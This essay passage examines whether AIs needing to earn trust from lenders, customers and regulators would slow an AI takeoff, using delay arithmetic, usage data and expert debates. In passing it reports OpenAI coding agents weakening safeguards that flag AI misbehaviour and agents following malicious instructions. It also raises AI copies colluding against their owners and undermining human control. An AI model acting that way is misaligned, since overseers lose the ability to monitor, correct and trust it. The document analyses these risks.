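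Frequent updates can therefore limit how much of a record an AI can build, which is worse for it than a delay. But a larger fleet raises that limit. With ten times as many cars, each version would drive 320 million miles in eight weeks, and nobody would need the old record. During a fast takeoff, developers might replace models more often, but they would probably also run many more copies, so a record might build faster or slower than it does now. More copies help only if the results of the work appear before the next update. Eight weeks is too short to learn much about how well a model designs bridges, no matter how many it designs.

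Developers can also test a new model on old problems. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software driving one of the vehicles. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The freight broker could try a new model on the 500 old bookings, and the solar company could do the same with its old projects. Developers can reuse such tests for each new model, although its predecessor's record doesn't carry over. The tests work best for dangers that someone has already encountered.

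### How quickly people trust AI in practice

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can let it work without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used these settings to measure how much freedom people give it.

New users let the tool run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among people who had used it at least 750 times, the share was more than 40%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. These figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out in February 2026, so even the most experienced users had used the tool for about five months at most.

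Some of the rise may have nothing to do with trust. Anthropic points out that people may be changing the default setting to suit their preferences as they get to know the product. People who distrusted the tool may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, at a rate of around 9%, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. Instead of approving every step, they seem to have watched the work and stepped in when something looked wrong. That is closer to the monitoring that Hu and colleagues recommend than to leaving a trusted employee alone.

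The study also suggests that users carry their trust over from one model to the next, presumably because the product and the developer stay the same. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Claude Code's longest stretches of work (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and jc-aiwiki notes that the rise was smooth across model releases. If users had needed to learn to trust each new model from scratch, they would probably have given it only short tasks at first. Better software and more ambitious tasks probably explain part of the rise too. Anthropic thinks the models could already handle more freedom than people gave them, which suggests that trust lagged behind ability, though only by months.

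Use has also grown quickly. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the proportion of projects that show signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

Most of this trust is given when little is at stake. A programmer can usually read what the tool has written, run tests and restore the old version if the new one fails. In the earlier formula, most of the loss is avoidable because problems show up early. Someone who lets an AI edit code for 45 minutes may be unwilling to let it sign a ten-year lithium contract, and 750 good programming sessions are poor evidence about how it would negotiate one.

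Businesses also adopt AI from developers they have good reason to distrust. In November the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) of the US Congress reported that American firms were already widely using Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The committees said firms used them because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops* that by March 2026 developers had published more than 100,000 variants of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

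Airbnb, for example, uses a customised Qwen model for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The food-delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, also use Chinese models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the three firms use them for tasks including customer service, coding and taking inventory.

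Security warnings haven't stopped this. In June the think tank CNAS (2026) warned that agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on American models. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees add that ordinary tests may miss some of the ways Chinese models behave differently.

A firm can use a model like this without trusting its developer much. Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb runs its version on servers in the United States, and that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. Both companies could test the weights themselves and choose what to connect them to. If the assistant gives a guest a wrong answer, Airbnb may have to refund a night's stay. A large business can therefore adopt a model for its price and performance, without any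 relationship with the developer, as long as each mistake is small.

Small decisions can still add up to a dependence that is hard to undo. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 another House committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. Removing it later took years and cost billions of dollars. Each carrier had made an ordinary purchase, and nobody had decided whether the country should depend on those suppliers. Businesses could come to depend on AI in the same way, without any bank or regulator ever being in a position to ask for its track record.

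## How much the delay would slow takeoff

The trust argument's fifth premise is that a takeoff requires deals with parties who insist on a track record. The argument needs this premise because a bank that insists on a track record can't slow a takeoff that doesn't need the bank. How true the premise is depends on the kind of work, since some of the work in a takeoff needs no new counterparties and some needs thousands.

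Software research inside an AI company needs the fewest new outside relationships, since the company already has the chips, staff and data. To buy more chips and build data centres, the company has to deal with chipmakers, landlords, utilities and lenders, though a large AI company already knows many of them. Wider industrial and economic expansion, with AI designing medicines, running mines and planning factories, involves hospitals, planning authorities, insurers and customers who may never have dealt with an AI company before.

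### What a wait does to a project

Suppose a project takes 48 months, with 12 spent waiting for somebody to trust the people behind it and 36 spent on design, paperwork and construction. If AI makes that work 100 times faster, it takes about eleven days, but the whole project still takes 12.4 months, which is only about four times faster than before. If a sponsor's backing also cuts the wait to one month, the project takes 1.4 months, which is about 35 times faster than the original 48 months.

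In general, if a project used to take *T* months including a wait of *W*, the wait is now *w* and everything else goes *s* times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of

*T* / (*w* + (*T* − *W*)/*s*)

Computer engineers call this kind of calculation Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors speed up a program when part of it can't be split between them. The table applies the formula to the 48-month project.

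| New wait | Other work 10 times faster | Other work 100 times faster | Other work takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.1 times | 3.9 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 7.3 times | 14 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 10 times | 35 times | 48 times |

With a 12-month wait, even an AI that does everything else instantly finishes the project only four times faster. Cutting the wait to one month would save 11 months, while going from 10 times faster to 100 times faster on everything else would save just over three. A very capable AI, like everyone else who stood to profit from the project, would therefore have good reason to try to shorten the wait by finding a sponsor, putting up collateral or designing a test that the bank would accept.

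The wait to earn trust matters less if the physical work stays slow. If AI makes the other work only three times faster, the project takes 24 months with the full wait and 13 months with the short one. Someone who expects robots and construction to improve slowly should expect a slow takeoff, but mostly because of the physical work rather than the wait for trust.

These figures assume that no other work can happen during the wait, which is often false. A firm might apply for its loan on the first day and design the factory while the bank decides. If all 36 months of other work can proceed without the loan, the 12-month wait adds no time. But once AI has cut that work to eleven days, the firm finishes it and then waits most of a year for the bank, so a wait that adds no time today could become the main cause of delay.

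A wait also delays each project without necessarily reducing how many get done. A company that starts one project a week, each with a year's wait, finishes nothing in the first year and then one a week. It could finish ten a week by starting ten a week. The wait limits growth only when later projects depend on earlier ones, for example because the bank won't finance a second factory until the company has repaid the loan for the first.

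A recurring delay would slow takeoff much more than a one-off delay. Suppose AI would otherwise double an industry's output every year, giving 1,024 times as much after ten years. With a single 12-month wait at the beginning, the industry has time for one fewer doubling and reaches 512 times its starting output. If every doubling needs its own 12-month wait on top of a year's work, output doubles only every two years and reaches 32 times its starting level.

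### Research inside an AI company

The leading AI companies gave different accounts in autumn 2026 of how much AI had sped up their own research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so better AI may not explain the whole rise. Google DeepMind, by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in a model safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

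The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if the calculation includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to the conclusions, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

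If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, its researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's abilities depend on how much computing the company uses to train it and on how efficient the training methods are. If the amount of computing grows no faster than before, the methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. To find better methods, researchers need their own labour and also chips for experiments. If these matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to

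√(labour × experiment computing)

With the same chips, labour then has to rise four to nine times. Because researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra roughly guesses that the labour speed-up is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate it at around twelvefold.

According to this formula, ten times the labour alone makes discovery only 3.2 times faster, while ten times the labour with four times the experiment chips makes it 6.3 times faster. A shortage of chips therefore slows this research, and the company eventually has to get more of them from outsiders. Lorica reports that METR still found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

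The company developing an AI has to trust it too, as outsiders do. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or release a system. Some of that work is leadership, but some is checking, which a company could skip if it fully trusted its agents. OpenAI has reason to keep checking. In October, according to EconoTimes, it reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

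Dario Amodei has proposed requiring companies that train a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later ones. Anthropic is trying this with a 14-day wait. Amodei's main aim is to keep AI from improving itself too quickly, but the rule would in effect put each new model on probation. Estimates of its effect are therefore a good guide to how much a recurring delay for trust would slow AI research.

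Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published such estimates in December 2026, along with one for Anthropic's decision to delay a single training run by six weeks. The figures in the table are medians from the group's model, as reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026).

| Delay | How often | What it postpones | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
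| Six weeks before training a model | Once | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14 days before using a new model for research | With every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14 days before using a new model for research | With every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research | With every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
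| 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research | With every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay slows progress so little because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model's estimate of the effect is slightly low, but even a full week of lost progress would be only a sixth of the delay. A wait for trust would also slow progress little if the company had plenty of other useful work.

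Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait before using each new AI model would delay superintelligence by a surprisingly short time, about twice the length of one wait, however many models came in between. A 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the newest.

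Many customers can also keep using an older AI system while they learn to trust a new one. A hospital that takes a year to trust each new system can go on using last year's, and it loses only the improvements the new one would have brought. This doesn't help the battery company get its first loan, because the bank has no older version of the company to trust.

These estimates come from a single model, with very wide ranges around its medians. A fixed wait would also set researchers back more if progress became much faster. Researchers limited to a 60-day-old model would have half the ability of the newest models if ability doubles every 60 days, but only 1/64 of it if ability doubles every ten days.

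### Chips and data centres

How far an AI company can get without new chips is uncertain. Forethought describes three feedback loops that could drive an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software, designs better chips or builds more chip factories. The software loop can run on existing chips. It would keep speeding up if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubled the efficiency of AI software, which Forethought's researchers think is quite possible. If they are right, AI could far surpass human ability, which is takeoff in the older sense, before anyone had to earn the trust of a new bank or landlord.

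The other two loops need chip plants, power stations and a lot of money. Suppose suppliers and lenders start small with a newcomer and double their exposure after every three months of good conduct. Going from $1 million to $1 billion would then take ten doublings, or about 30 months. Being clever wouldn't shorten this unless the newcomer persuaded somebody to skip some of the steps. But the newcomer's deals would still grow 16-fold every year, far faster than any economy has ever grown.

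The newcomer's wait depends heavily on how much lenders trust it with at the start. At the same rate, a company already trusted with $10 billion reaches $1 trillion in 20 months, while one that starts at $1 million takes five years. Each tenfold increase in the starting amount shortens the wait by about ten months.

AI companies' existing relationships can remove this limit when the companies want more of what they already buy, from the same sellers, in amounts those sellers can afford to lose. A chipmaker that has been paid for $10 billion of chips doesn't need a trial order before it sells another $10 billion. A start-up without such a history can overcome the limit with a guarantee, like those Google gave for Fluidstack's data centres, or by borrowing against its chips and a contract with a creditworthy customer, as CoreWeave did.

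The need to earn trust limits a company again when it outgrows its old partners, because each partner can afford to lose only so much, no matter how much it trusts the company. The company may also need a new kind of partner, such as a rural utility, and have to earn its trust. Even an old partner may require the company to earn trust again before its AI can sign contracts without a person's approval.

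A lender to a company the size of OpenAI or Google would probably worry about the size of the loan long before it worried about the company's record. With a new AI company that has no sponsor, the lender would worry about the record first. The need for trust may therefore affect which companies lead a takeoff more than it affects when the takeoff happens.

### The wider economy

Outside the AI industry, the case for delay rests mostly on history. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, argued in 2024 that big technological transitions are slow. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Steam engines took more than fifty years to become widely used in factories, and about a hundred in ships and trains. Two centuries after Newcomen's engine, farmers were still ploughing with horses. Electric motors took about fifty years to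 transform factories, partly because owners had to rearrange the whole building to benefit from them. Crawford expects AI to bring a great deal of growth, but over decades.

Trust plays almost no part in this history. Newcomen's engine could pump but not turn a wheel, burned too much coal, and was far too heavy for a carriage. Engineers had to solve these problems one after another, but a very capable AI might solve similar ones quickly. Crawford comes closest to the trust argument in saying that AI doesn't yet suit uses where reliability is critical.

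Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that Crawford should have compared AI with immigrants rather than with earlier technologies. New technologies take decades to spread, but an educated and enterprising immigrant can find a place in the economy within years, months or even weeks. The immigrant looks for opportunities and works out how to use them, so nobody has to redesign a factory first. Byrnes thought AI still needed a major breakthrough before it could do this, but that such breakthroughs can come fast.

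Another participant objected that hardly any immigrants rise that quickly, and that most start with odd jobs. Someone might move to New York and soon be running an important desk at JP Morgan, but only because they already had rank and a reputation at home.

This is a good objection, and it is a small-scale version of the trust argument. But the banker example also shows how to avoid the wait, because JP Morgan accepts a reputation earned elsewhere. An AI that has its developer's backing from the start is more like the banker than like the person doing odd jobs.

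Odd jobs can also add up. To use invented numbers, if ten million copies of an AI each did $50 worth of small jobs a day, they would earn more than $180 billion a year, even if no customer ever trusted one of them with more than $50. Customers can also switch to AI quickly. The writer Gwern Branwen described asking artists about ornamental capital letters for his website, which might have cost thousands of dollars and taken months. When image generators became good enough, he dropped the artists that night. He could see whether a letter looked right, so he didn't need the generator to have a track record.

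Large totals therefore don't always require large deals, which weakens the fifth premise. But nobody can build a chip plant through $50 jobs alone, and an AI that earned $180 billion would still need someone to sell it the land and machinery.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that the world outside AI companies will determine the pace of change. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative but aren't thought of as a separate species. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra, Narayanan argues that AI often has to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks in real organisations, and that people may not want to be the guinea pigs while it learns. He expects the effect on everyone else to be gradual, whatever happens inside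 AI companies.

Customers' reluctance to be guinea pigs is a matter of trust, but the AI would need real-world data even if every customer trusted it completely. Narayanan says that evidence against his view would include AI that learned from games or simulations and then did well at messier tasks. Better simulations would shorten the wait for data and might also reassure some customers.

Cotra replies that he is asking when AI will take the last job, which depends on the most cautious hospitals and law firms. She is asking where the first explosive consequences might appear. The least cautious people could cause those on their own, and anyone using AI to do harm won't wait for a regulator's approval. She also worries that AI companies will put nearly all their AI to work on building better AI, so that the outside world would see little change for a while and then a great deal at once.

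The trust argument has the same weakness. A survey showing that 90% of manufacturers wouldn't let an AI plan a factory would be good evidence of how soon most factories will change, but not of how soon the other 10% will start to grow.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace more than AI's abilities do. But they call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and want to measure whether it is starting to improve itself. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

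They are also impatient with people who point to a bottleneck and stop there. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, or whether regulators could work differently. So even the best-known proponents of the view that the transition will be slow don't treat the length of the wait as fixed, and they would like to shorten it.

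Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, partly because regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration require it. The AI Futures Project doubts that these limits are as strong as the two think. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives the counterexample of a hugely influential website that had just released an untested update. The group's larger objection is that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself and become capable enough to make such limits irrelevant.

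One careless website is weak evidence about hospitals and banks. The larger objection is also missing a step, because even a superhuman AI can't make a two-year loan fall due in a week. It would have to find lenders who would lend to it without first seeing a loan repaid, or do without lenders.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists obstacles that intelligence alone can't overcome at once, including slow experiments, missing data, physical laws, and people's rules and reluctance to change. He expects these to hold AI back heavily at first, but he thinks intelligence will gradually find ways around most of them, though not around physical laws. For example, a company that can't run a trial in one country might run it in another, or develop a test that makes a shorter trial acceptable.

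Amodei forecasts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. That is about ten times the old pace, but much slower than the AI can think. For the 48-month project to go ten times faster, its 12-month wait would have to fall below five months, however quickly the AI did everything else. His forecast therefore already assumes that people will learn to trust AI's results much faster than they trust new results now.

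Amodei has since become more worried about speed than about delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up. He would not need to ask for this if he expected the need for trust to delay AI research for long.

### Pressure to trust early

A company that waits to trust AI can lose ground to a rival that doesn't. Cotra suggests to Narayanan that people could end up as "CEOs on paper" who let AI make every decision, because they would lose to other companies that do so if they didn't. Narayanan agrees that things are heading this way, but he expects it to take decades and compares it to how no company can now manage without the internet.

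Researchers at OpenAI already value their AI agents highly. In a survey that asked about a hypothetical trade-off, the median researcher would have given up 30% of their team's computing or 40% of its staff to keep them, EconoTimes reports. On those estimates, a laboratory that banned coding agents until they had a five-year record would give its competitors a large advantage.

How quickly competition spreads AI use through an industry depends on whether cautious firms copy bold ones or lose market share to them. Suppose firms that trust AI early start with 5% of an industry's output and double their output every year, while the rest grow by 3% a year. The early firms would produce half of the industry's output after about four and a half years. If they grew by 30% a year instead, it would take more than twelve years. Copying could be much quicker, since a board can change its mind at one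 meeting after seeing a rival's results.

Trusting AIs early can also lengthen the delay. If one of the bold firms lets an AI manage its money and the AI loses all of it, lenders may ask every AI-run company for a longer record. Institutions without direct rivals also have less reason to hurry. A slow planning authority may lose a factory to another town, but a faster authority won't replace it. Hospitals do compete for patients, but a hospital that loses patients' records by using an untested AI will probably attract few.

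### When AI systems trade with one another

If counterparties are slow because they are people, AI-run companies could try to deal with each other instead. Suppose one AI runs a lithium mine and another runs a battery factory. Both can read a contract in seconds, inspect each other's accounts continuously, and approve each increase in credit as soon as the last payment arrives, instead of waiting for a monthly credit committee.

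Other parts of the delay would remain. The factory still has to see how the mine does in a bad year, and an AI has as much reason as a person to guard against being cheated. Two companies that use the same model might trust each other sooner, since each could test its own copy to see how the other was likely to act. But the copies would have the same blind spots, and if the model had bad intentions, they could cooperate against the companies' owners. In her conversation with Narayanan, Cotra raises a similar worry that powerful AI systems might work together to undermine human control.

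There is little sign of an economy like this yet, and even the blockchain registries of agents showed hardly any real business.

Even a large group of AI companies that trusted one another would have to buy some things from people, who own the land, the power grids and most of the mines, and who issue the permits. Suppose each product the AI companies make requires a fixed amount of electrical equipment, and the equipment makers will increase their sales to AI companies by at most 50% a year. Once the AI companies had used up any spare equipment, they could grow by no more than 50% a year, even if they trusted one another completely. To grow faster, they would have to use less equipment per product or make it themselves. Making it would first require a site, a permit and a grid connection, and the people who provide these may want to see a track record.
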